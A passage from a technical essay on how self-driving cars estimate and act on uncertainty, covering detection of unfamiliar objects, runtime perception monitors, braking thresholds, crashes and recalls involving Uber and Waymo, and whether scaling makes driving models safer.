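The simple estimator can fail in driving because it detects a drop in accuracy only if confidence drops too. If a network confidently misreads foreign road signs, those images stay above the threshold, the estimator counts them as correct, and the temperature is again set too low. A few hundred labelled images from the new city would be a better basis for setting the temperature, at least for common objects.

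### Objects that were not in the training data

Some objects are new to the network altogether. A detector that has learned ten classes has no score for "mattress", so it must either give the mattress one of the ten labels or treat it as background. One way to notice such objects is to measure how far their features are from those of the training objects. If the features of a class have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a common measure for an object with features $f$ is

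$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

The covariance matters because features vary by different amounts. Suppose one feature of pedestrians averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another, unrelated feature averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Objects at (6, 2) and (5, 3) are both one unit from the average pedestrian, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is ten, so the system would flag the second. The density in *Query2Uncertainty* serves a similar purpose for features with a more complicated distribution.

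Density estimates can identify unfamiliar objects only if the features are suitable. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues fitted densities directly to the pixels of photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs. Features from a trained network usually work better, but feature collapse can still give a mattress features very similar to those of cars.

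#### Measuring it on whole images

Researchers usually report how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar example gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 50% is chance. For object detectors, it is hard to decide which boxes count as unfamiliar. A litter bin may appear in thousands of training images without a label, so a box around one is neither a known object nor a new one.

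Oksuz and colleagues avoid this by judging whole images. They define an unfamiliar image, which the detector should reject, as one that contains none of the classes the detector knows. Their warning score is the average of 1 minus confidence over the three most confident boxes in the image, and doesn't use feature distance. For a Faster R-CNN trained on street scenes, an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one 97.3% of the time. Adding up the uncertainty of all the boxes instead gave 27.1%, much worse than chance, probably because a busy street produces many doubtful boxes.

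Results depend on how much the images differ from the training images. For the same network trained on everyday photographs, the figure was 99.8% for house numbers but 83.7% for other everyday scenes. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that detectors are naturally good at this task. They suggest this is because training includes far more background regions than objects, perhaps 1,000 times as many, so detectors learn to give low scores to most things.

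That is reassuring for rejecting a picture of a house number, but much less so for handling a mattress on a motorway. An image with three clearly visible cars and a mattress has three confident boxes, so its warning score is low and the system accepts it. Low confidence in the mattress counts as success in this kind of test, but in a car it may mean that the detector discards the box and the planner gets no information about the obstacle.

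#### False alarms

A score of 97.3% can also mean many false alarms. If the warning scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images would also flag 14% of the familiar ones. With a score of 83.7%, it would flag 60%. These figures are rough because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly.

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because truly unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one image in 100,000 contains one, and the detector flags 95% of those images and only 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 1,050 false alarms for every correct one. A car that braked each time would endanger the traffic behind it. Engineers could raise the threshold until false alarms are tolerable, but the detector would then miss more of the unfamiliar objects. The scores are easier to use away from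 the car, for example to pick out recordings for people to label, since a false alarm there wastes only a little of somebody's time.

### Monitors that look for perception errors

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks for errors in a car's perception system while the car is driving. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) reviews such monitors for modular systems and sorts them into four groups.

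The simplest monitors track the detector's confidence, or the disagreement among several networks, and raise an alert when it crosses a threshold. They are only as reliable as the confidence estimates, which can be misleading in fog and new places.

Other monitors predict the detector's performance directly. For example, a second network might learn from the detector's internal activations to recognise frames in which the detector finds too few objects. This can warn of missed objects even when every box the detector does output has high confidence. But there are no labels on the road to check the monitor's predictions against, and the monitor depends on its own training data. If neither network was trained on snow, both may fail in it.

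A third group of methods checks for contradictions between outputs. If the tracker predicts a pedestrian beside the van and the detector reports nothing there, one of them is wrong. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that this assumes enough correct outputs to expose the incorrect ones. If the detector never found the pedestrian, the tracker has no basis for predicting one, and no contradiction arises.

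The last group of monitors compares the current situation with stored records of where the system did well or badly. If the detector has often failed on a street in low evening sun, such a monitor could raise an alert before it fails there again. The monitor is of little use on a street the fleet has never visited.

When a monitor raises an alert, a car that drives without human backup can perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as stopping at the roadside, while one that relies on a person can ask them to take over. False alarms disrupt the drive in either case. A monitor that checked once a second and raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would cause a needless stop or takeover request about every 2.8 hours of driving.

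### Signs and surfaces that someone has altered

People can also cause confident errors on purpose by adding stickers or printed patterns to a sign or road surface. Researchers have found patterns that sharply raise the score of a wrong class, or hide an object from a detector, while a person still sees the scene correctly. Because the alteration itself produces the high score, a temperature fitted on ordinary signs offers little protection.

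Most demonstrations used research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on sign recognition in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular system, but they often failed on others, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

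One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attack has to work throughout the car's approach. An attack that hid the sign in 95% of frames would hide it in 20 consecutive frames only 36% of the time, if the frames were independent. Memory makes a fake sign more effective, however, because the system may need to recognise it only briefly to store it.

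## How the vehicle acts on confidence, and where driving has failed

A probability from the perception system affects driving only when the planner acts on it. The planner can brake, slow down, continue or request help from a remote worker, and the best choice depends on both the probability and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### When to brake

Suppose the system gives a probability $p$ that a shape ahead is a real obstacle, and the car can only brake or drive on. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of braking for nothing and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of driving on when the obstacle is real. Braking then costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ on average, and driving on costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The car should brake when driving on would cost more:

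$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

This is the same rule that Taylor and colleagues used for keeping a doubtful box, with $\lambda$ as the ratio of the two losses. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 1/1000.

Suppose the system gives a certain kind of shape a 0.0005 probability of being a real obstacle, but the actual fraction is 0.003. The table gives the average harm, counting one false stop as 1.

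| Probability of an obstacle | Cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (reported) | 0.5 | 1.0 | Drive on |
| 0.003 (true) | 3.0 | 1.0 | Brake |

The car drives on, although the expected loss is three times that of braking. Its confidence implies 50 obstacles in 100,000 such encounters, but there would be 300.

This gap of a quarter of a percentage point would barely affect the expected calibration error, as with claims of near-certainty. If the system reported 0.9 for another kind of shape and the true frequency was 0.6, the gap would be 30 points and count 120 times as heavily. But the car would brake at either probability, and rightly so. A calibration error changes what the car does only if the reported and true probabilities are on opposite sides of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, calibration therefore matters most at very low scores.

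Very low obstacle probabilities are hard to check. If a detector assigns a probability of 0.0005 to each of 1,000 labelled shapes, but the true frequency is 0.003, a tester would expect to find three real obstacles and would have a 5% chance of finding none. The planner also cannot use these probabilities if the detector discards low-scoring boxes first.

The ratio of 999 is an assumption, and the decision to brake depends on it. At a true frequency of 0.003, braking is better only if a miss does more than about 332 times as much harm as a false stop. The ratio should also vary with the situation. A hard stop on a motorway with a lorry close behind is far more dangerous than one on an empty street, and hitting a cardboard box does much less harm than hitting a child.

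A real car can also slow down. Suppose slowing does a twentieth as much harm as a false stop and prevents 80% of the harm from a real obstacle. Comparing the average harm of continuing, slowing and stopping in the same way gives two thresholds. The car should slow down when the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.00006 and stop when it is above about 0.0047. The reported 0.0005 and the true 0.003 both fall between these thresholds, so the car slows down either way and the calibration error does no harm. However, the lower threshold is now about one in 16,000, so by the rule of three it would take about 48,000 cases, all without an obstacle, to show that a group of shapes belongs below it.

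### The cost of stopping too often

A low threshold causes many needless stops. Suppose a car passes two ambiguous shapes per mile, such as shadows or plastic bags, and correctly gives each a 0.002 probability of being a real obstacle. With a threshold of 0.001, it stops twice a mile, and only one stop in 500 is for a real obstacle. Passengers would give up on such a car, and drivers behind it might hit it.

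Better calibration wouldn't help here, because the score of 0.002 is already correct. The car needs evidence that distinguishes real obstacles from bags, so that most of the scores fall to nearly zero and a few rise. Sometimes the next frame provides that evidence, and the car can wait for it if it will still have room to stop.

Asking for help can also cause delays. Suppose 1,200 cars each send one question an hour to remote staff, and each answer takes a minute. Answering them all keeps 20 people busy. If something makes every car ask once every five minutes, the service needs 240 people. With only 20, most of the cars have to wait, some of them in the middle of a junction.

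### Setting speed by uncertainty

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, connected a network's uncertainty directly to a car's speed. Their October 2025 experiment used one driverless racing car from a student competition, on tracks marked with traffic cones. The network used the camera image to assign the track ahead to one of seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right.

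The car's software used a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes as well as to single ones. For example, it might put 0.6 on "medium or hard left" and 0.4 on "medium left". Splitting the shared 0.6 evenly gives ordinary probabilities of 0.7 for medium and 0.3 for hard. The software then calculated the entropy of these probabilities and used it to limit the car's speed.

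| Entropy | Speed allowed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | All of the requested speed |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | None (throttle off) |

With seven classes, entropy can't exceed 2.81 bits. (The study gives the unit as nats at one point, but the maximum would then be 1.95, too low for the car ever to slow down.) If probability is split evenly among four classes, entropy is 2 bits, so the car would keep its full speed when four layouts were equally likely.

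The car slowed when its uncertainty rose. On a normal lap of about 80 seconds, it ran close to the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed briefly in the more complex turns and nearly stopped in some of the tightest sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the entropy was often above 2.6 and the speed repeatedly fell almost to zero.

This shows that the connection can work in real time on a real car, but not that it makes the car safer. Manchingal and colleagues don't report how often the car hit a cone or left the track with and without the speed limits. A car that slowed just as much at random moments would have been a useful comparison. The near-stops on a familiar track would also be a problem on a public road.

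The data set had only 1,187 images, of which 268 showed deliberately confusing layouts and were used only for testing. The random-set network correctly classified 75.5% of 184 ordinary test images, compared with 67.9% for a conventional network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. When it confused a hard right turn with an easy left, its average entropy was 2.31, which would have slowed the car only to 80%. This error is less serious because separate software planned the car's path from the positions of the cones.

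Entropy is also a poor substitute for the braking rule, because it measures how undecided the network is and ignores the consequences of being wrong. If a network assigns 0.999 to "clear road" and 0.001 to "pedestrian", the entropy is about 0.01 bits, far too low to slow the racing car. Yet with a cost ratio of 999, the car is exactly at the threshold for braking.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is still one of the most detailed public accounts of a failure in driving software.

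Radar and lidar first registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the investigators' early findings. At that speed, a car covers about 115 metres in six seconds, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it within 26 metres.

The software classified her at different times as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, each with different expectations about where she would go. The NTSB, quoted in Streetsblog SF (2019), linked the changing classification to the system's failure to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the system did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

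About 1.3 seconds before impact, the software determined that the car needed to make an emergency stop, but Uber had disabled computer-controlled emergency braking to reduce erratic behaviour. If the car had still been doing 43 mph and had braked hard at that moment, it would have hit her at roughly 10 mph. Instead, it began to slow gradually and alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact, according to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash on DeepLearning.AI's site.

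Uber had avoided false emergency stops by preventing the system from making any, including necessary ones. In terms of the braking rule, no probability was high enough to trigger an emergency stop. The company relied on the operator to compensate, and the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

The investigation found failures in perception (the changing classes), in decision (the wrong path and the disabled brakes) and in human supervision. The changing classes don't show that the detector was badly calibrated, because a label can switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" at a confidence of 0.51 or of 0.95. The crash also involved development software from 2018, which Uber said it had since improved, so it is little evidence of how often current systems fail.

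### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that many of Waymo's cars blocked streets. The cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that this is right. Waymo later said that the outage had caused a surge in these requests, and that slow answers had added to the congestion.

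According to Waymo, the cars did not misread the signals, and asking staff for help was a reasonable choice for any one car. But cars became unsure at hundreds of junctions at the same time. A threshold for asking that works on an ordinary day can produce more requests than staff can handle when a whole city loses power. The planner should take the queue of requests into account, because waiting ten minutes for an answer is much worse than waiting ten seconds.

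Outsiders can't check how large the surge was or how long the cars waited. Referring to the episode, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymo "doesn't have a great track record of being overtly transparent with their data".

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymos stopped but then drove on too early. The best source is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator, but manufacturers write these reports, so the explanation is Waymo's own. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in this report and in the two from 2026 on floods and construction zones. None of the three includes confidence values, so they can show whether a car recognised something but not whether it was overconfident.

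Waymo traces the problem to an interaction between two parts of the software. One rule required the car to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule hadn't caused this problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road. Based on the record, the fault seems to lie in prediction and decision rather than in detection of the lights or the stop arm. The cars had stopped or begun to stop before moving off.

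Waymo changed the rule so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority, and installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 police citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. But in one of 19 violations that the Austin school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

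The same article reports that in November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget reports that the query is also meant to identify the causes of the later incidents, so it is too early to say whether perception or decision-making caused them.

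In one of them, the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a question about the bus's signals, which caused or contributed to the incident. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, including one just before the agent answered and another directly behind the Waymo. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the use of remote staff.

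A planner can treat a human answer as evidence instead of as an order. Suppose the car gives a 0.9 probability that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08$$

If passing an active bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability that the bus is active is above 0.01. The investigators haven't published the car's probability, if it calculated one.

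### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

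Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to the company, they could slow but not stop after detecting a flooded, possibly impassable lane on a higher-speed road. Since the vehicles had detected the water, the failure appears to have been mainly in deciding how to respond.

Slowing down helps with a half-hidden pedestrian, but it helps much less in deep water, which can sweep away a slow car too. In the earlier calculation, slowing was worthwhile because it prevented 80% of the harm. If it prevented none, it would never be the best choice, and the car would have to choose between stopping and continuing at the same speed.

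Confidence may also have played a part. The system may have given a low probability to the water being too deep, or given a high one but had no rule for stopping. The recall report's wording, "potentially untraversable", fits both explanations. Engineers would need the system's probabilities for many flooded roads, along with measurements of the water's depth, to find out whether the probability was wrong.

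Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It did not depend on the car making a better decision. A final software fix was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

### Freeway construction zones

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 incidents in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In six of the incidents, in Phoenix in April, the cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. Perception failed in these cases, although a map showing the planned closures might have kept the cars out.

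The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when the cars drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so perception, decision or both could have been at fault. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who told CBS San Francisco that on a trip in May there were construction signs and flashing lights, and the car sped up.

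Of the 13 incidents, one happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next probably will too, whereas human drivers who miss a sign usually do so independently. Because of the shared software, the 13 incidents give less information about the variety of possible failures than 13 unrelated ones would.

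Waymo's fix addressed both explanations. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and reduced speed whenever the car detected it might be in one. The last change lowers the confidence needed for a mild response, like the option to slow down in the braking example. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help, and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

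The fix did not end the closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one recent case, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

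On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall because its cars had driven into closed lanes. According to Rivers' article of 30 November, the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a remedy and had taken its cars off freeways nationwide in the meantime. The available accounts of this recall don't explain whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove on anyway.

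### A hidden police officer

Waymo filed a second recall for the same 4,488 vehicles that day, over hand signals. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian summary of the filing, describes the crash behind it. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

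The car had read the officer's signal correctly at first. TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture once the officer was out of sight. That is plausible, but the car might instead have remembered the gesture and wrongly decided that it no longer applied. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

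When a passing lorry hides an officer who has told the car to wait, the planner can gradually lower its probability that the officer still wants the car to wait. If that probability starts near 1 and halves every second, it takes about ten seconds to fall below 0.001, which might be long enough for the lorry to pass and the officer to reappear. A slower fade would be safer if the officer stayed hidden for longer, but would also leave the car blocking the junction after the officer had left.

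## Whether larger models are safer models

Language models have improved greatly as developers increased their size and training data together, so a company whose cars drive into closed lanes might try a larger network. There is fairly good evidence that larger driving models make fewer errors on average. The evidence is mixed on whether their confidence is more trustworthy and whether they cope better with rare and altered conditions, both of which matter more for safety than average error.

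### Average performance

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of trained models, that relates their error to their size, their training data or the amount of computation spent on training them. A common form is

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b} + L_\infty$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $b$ sets how quickly the error falls, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that the error approaches but never gets below.

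In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling curves to 84 models they had trained on Waymo's data, which covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of history, a map and the state of the traffic lights to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The models took lists of objects as input instead of camera images, so the study doesn't cover detection.

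The researchers set seven compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each one. For a fixed budget, a larger model can process fewer training examples, so an intermediate size works best. As compute $C$ increased, the best model size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples grew as $C^{0.44}$. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers describe model size as growing 1.5 times as fast as data, referring to the ratio of the two exponents.

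Baniodeh and colleagues studied small driving models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. For the same training compute, the best driving model had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. They suggest that driving may need less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning, and that models need a lot of data to learn uncommon situations because so much driving is in a straight line.

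The researchers also tested the models in closed loop. After brief extra training to follow a route, each model drove through 30-second simulated scenes, choosing a new plan ten times a second. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided with something, or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. They adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, so that a model couldn't reduce its collisions just by driving timidly. Failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve with the same general shape as the one for prediction error.

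This is good evidence that scaling improves driving as well as prediction. But the failure count combines collisions with differences in progress, so the curve for collisions alone could be steeper or flatter. Model size and data also grew together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. According to the study, its range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for failures.

#### More driving data for a camera network

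Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, varied the training data from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their network received camera images, the car's current motion and a navigation command, and predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. The test recordings came from different areas than the training recordings. The table gives the average error at the end of the path for a network with 18.4 million parameters.

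| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 91.8% | 0.90 m | 0.88 m |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.79 m | 1.73 m |
| Changing lanes | 3.0% | 1.58 m | 1.54 m |

Across all manoeuvres, doubling the data reduced the error by only 2.6%. The fitted floor was only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, which left little room for improvement even though the fitted exponent of about −0.4 would by itself suggest rapid improvement. According to the fit, reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. These figures may be too low, because a curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192.

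A larger network, with 31.5 million parameters, needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller network's best result. Limited capacity was therefore one reason the smaller network stopped improving.

However, the gains didn't carry over to closed-loop driving. Naumann and colleagues tested the networks in a simulator on two motorway routes with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Enlarging the planning component didn't help, nor did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

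The two studies differ too much to contradict each other directly. Naumann and colleagues deliberately used a simple network that interpreted simulated camera images and had no memory of earlier frames, whereas Waymo's models received object positions and several seconds of history. The results suggest that scaling can improve closed-loop driving, but that a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee an improvement. Jeon and colleagues' much smaller imitation policy also showed no noticeable improvement after about 20,000 scenes.

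More recent work on larger networks has found the same pattern of diminishing returns. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted a scaling law to networks of up to 1.1 billion parameters that generate driving video. The loss was still falling at the largest size, and the fitted curve implies that a network of 9 billion parameters would remove about 36% of the remaining loss above the floor.

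### The price of a tenfold improvement

Suppose a system's failures fall as training compute to the power $-b$, with no floor. Cutting them to a tenth then takes

$$10^{1/b}$$

times as much compute. The table works this out for two illustrative exponents. It also gives the data a developer would need if the data had to grow as $C^{0.44}$, starting from Waymo's 447,000 hours.

| Exponent | Compute needed | Data needed |
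|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2,150 times as much | 13 million hours |
| −0.1 | 10 billion times as much | 11 billion hours |

At 4 million miles a week and an assumed 25 mph, Waymo's fleet drives about 160,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 13 million hours would take about a year and a half, but collecting 11 billion would take more than 1,300 years. A small difference in the exponent can therefore determine whether a tenfold improvement is difficult or impossible, and such a difference is hard to measure over a narrow range of compute.

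Scaling helps less if the error has a floor, a level that more compute cannot lower. If a system fails 100 times in a test and 20 of those failures belong to the floor, no amount of compute can bring the total below 20. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a curve with a floor fitted all their measures better than one without. They don't know whether the floor reflects the unpredictability of traffic or limits of the study, such as overlapping training examples and simplified inputs. If the study's limits are the cause, better data or sensors could lower it.

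Developers can also improve a system without more compute, for example by collecting better examples or changing the design. The calculation only shows what to expect from scaling up the same approach.

### Rare crashes

A curve fitted to average error mainly reflects performance in common situations. In Naumann and colleagues' data, more than 90% of the driving was lane keeping, so a network's average error could fall even if it got worse at turning.

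Serious crashes are far rarer than turns. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the 5.6 million miles that Waymo's models learned from would include only about one such crash, and the safety drivers may well have had none. The models could still learn from near misses and from the ordinary behaviour that prevents crashes, but the training loss and the curve fitted to it give little direct information about how often a model would seriously injure someone.

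Different kinds of failure can decline at different rates as compute increases. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times in a large test, with 990 common failures and 10 rare ones. The number of common failures falls as compute to the power −0.3, while the number of rare failures falls only as compute to the power −0.05.

| Compute | Common failures | Rare failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
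| 1,000 times as much | 125 | 7 | 132 |
| 1 million times as much | 16 | 5 | 21 |

The total falls by 98%, but the rare failures fall by only half. If the common failures are awkward stops and the rare ones injure people, the system has become much better to ride in but only moderately safer. A curve fitted to the totals in the first two rows would have an exponent of −0.29 and would not show that the rare failures fall more slowly.

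Rare failures could instead fall faster than common ones, particularly if a small model already handles ordinary driving well. Waymo's closed-loop result gives this some support, because the researchers chose the test scenes for being interesting and varied. But nobody can tell from the total alone which of the two is happening.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open-source language models as planners for robots. The rate of safe plans rose with model size, but only 0.45 times as fast as the rate of workable plans. The study treats the rate of safe plans as roughly the rate of workable plans multiplied by a measure of safety awareness, which stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of model size.

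Suppose a small language model produces workable robot plans for 50% of tasks, and 45% of those plans are safe. A large model produces workable plans for 90% of tasks, and 50% of those are safe. The large model gives safe, workable plans for 45% of tasks, compared with 22.5% for the small one. But the share of tasks with a workable but dangerous plan also rises, from 27.5% to 45%. Robot planning with language models is a different task from driving, so the numbers don't transfer, but the example shows why a developer should count dangerous outputs directly.

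### Confidence in larger models

Early evidence suggested that larger networks were worse calibrated. When Guo and colleagues made a ResNet deeper or wider in 2017, its error rate on CIFAR-100 fell but its expected calibration error rose. The extra capacity let the network produce more extreme scores.

Calibration does not always worsen with model size as much as it did in older designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) compared newer image classifiers and found a much smaller decline. Neither size nor the amount of pre-training fully explained the differences in calibration between models, and the researchers concluded that architecture was a major factor.

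Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Decision Learning* that confidence became more informative as models got larger. They asked four vision-language models, which process images and text together, to draw boxes around abnormalities in brain scans. The models, all from the Qwen2.5-VL family, had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. One set of scans covered 281 rare conditions and the other covered three common types of tumour.

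The confidence in this study isn't a probability from the model's last layer. Li and colleagues ran each model on the original scan and on seven slightly rotated, resized or flipped versions. They then converted the boxes back to the original position and checked whether they agreed. The score for a box is

$$0.6 \times \text{share of versions in which it appears} + 0.4 \times \text{average overlap}$$

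If a box reappears in six of the seven altered versions, it appears in seven of eight counting the original, a rate of 0.875. With an average overlap of 0.8, its score is 0.845. Li and colleagues compared these scores with how well each box overlapped the true abnormality.

| Parameters | Average score, rare conditions | Average true overlap, rare conditions | Correlation, rare conditions | Correlation, common tumours |
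|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.096 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.331 | −0.037 |
| 32 billion | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.528 | 0.622 |
| 72 billion | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.535 | 0.597 |

The score was almost useless for telling good boxes from bad ones with the smallest model, but moderately useful with the two largest. Most of the improvement had appeared by 32 billion parameters, and more than doubling the size after that made hardly any difference.

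Li and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but a correlation mainly measures whether higher scores go with better boxes. Adding 0.3 to every score would leave it unchanged. In rare conditions, the largest model's scores averaged 0.68 while the overlap of its boxes averaged only 0.36, so the scores were still much too high if read as predictions of overlap. A correction fitted on labelled scans could remove much of that gap, though labelled scans of rare conditions are scarce. The correction could do little to improve how the scores rank the boxes, and at a correlation of 0.535, the score accounts for only about 29% of the variation in overlap.

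The method also has to run the model eight times per image. A hospital can wait for that, but a car would have to compare successive camera frames instead, and an error that persists from frame to frame would look like agreement.

### Smoothness and the number of parameters

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger networks to be more robust. A network is smooth if its Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest change in output per unit of change in input, is low. A smooth network can't switch from "pedestrian" to "clear road" because of a few slightly altered pixels.

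In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than simply fitting it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ must have

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof assumes that the training labels contain some random noise and that the network fits them more closely than it could by learning only the true pattern. The network must therefore have matched some of the noise. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same output for most inputs, so the probability that any particular one matches the noise by chance is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. For one of them to match the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges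 to the formula above.

About a million parameters are enough to fit a million training images whose content varies in 1,000 independent ways, but $L$ would then be at least about 32. Reducing that lower bound to 1 takes a billion parameters.

The theorem gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so a network with a billion parameters can still be extremely sensitive. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out in a particular way and that the parameters are not astronomically large. The limit applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels. Smoothness protects only against small changes in the input, and dense fog changes almost every pixel.

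#### "Bigger is safer"

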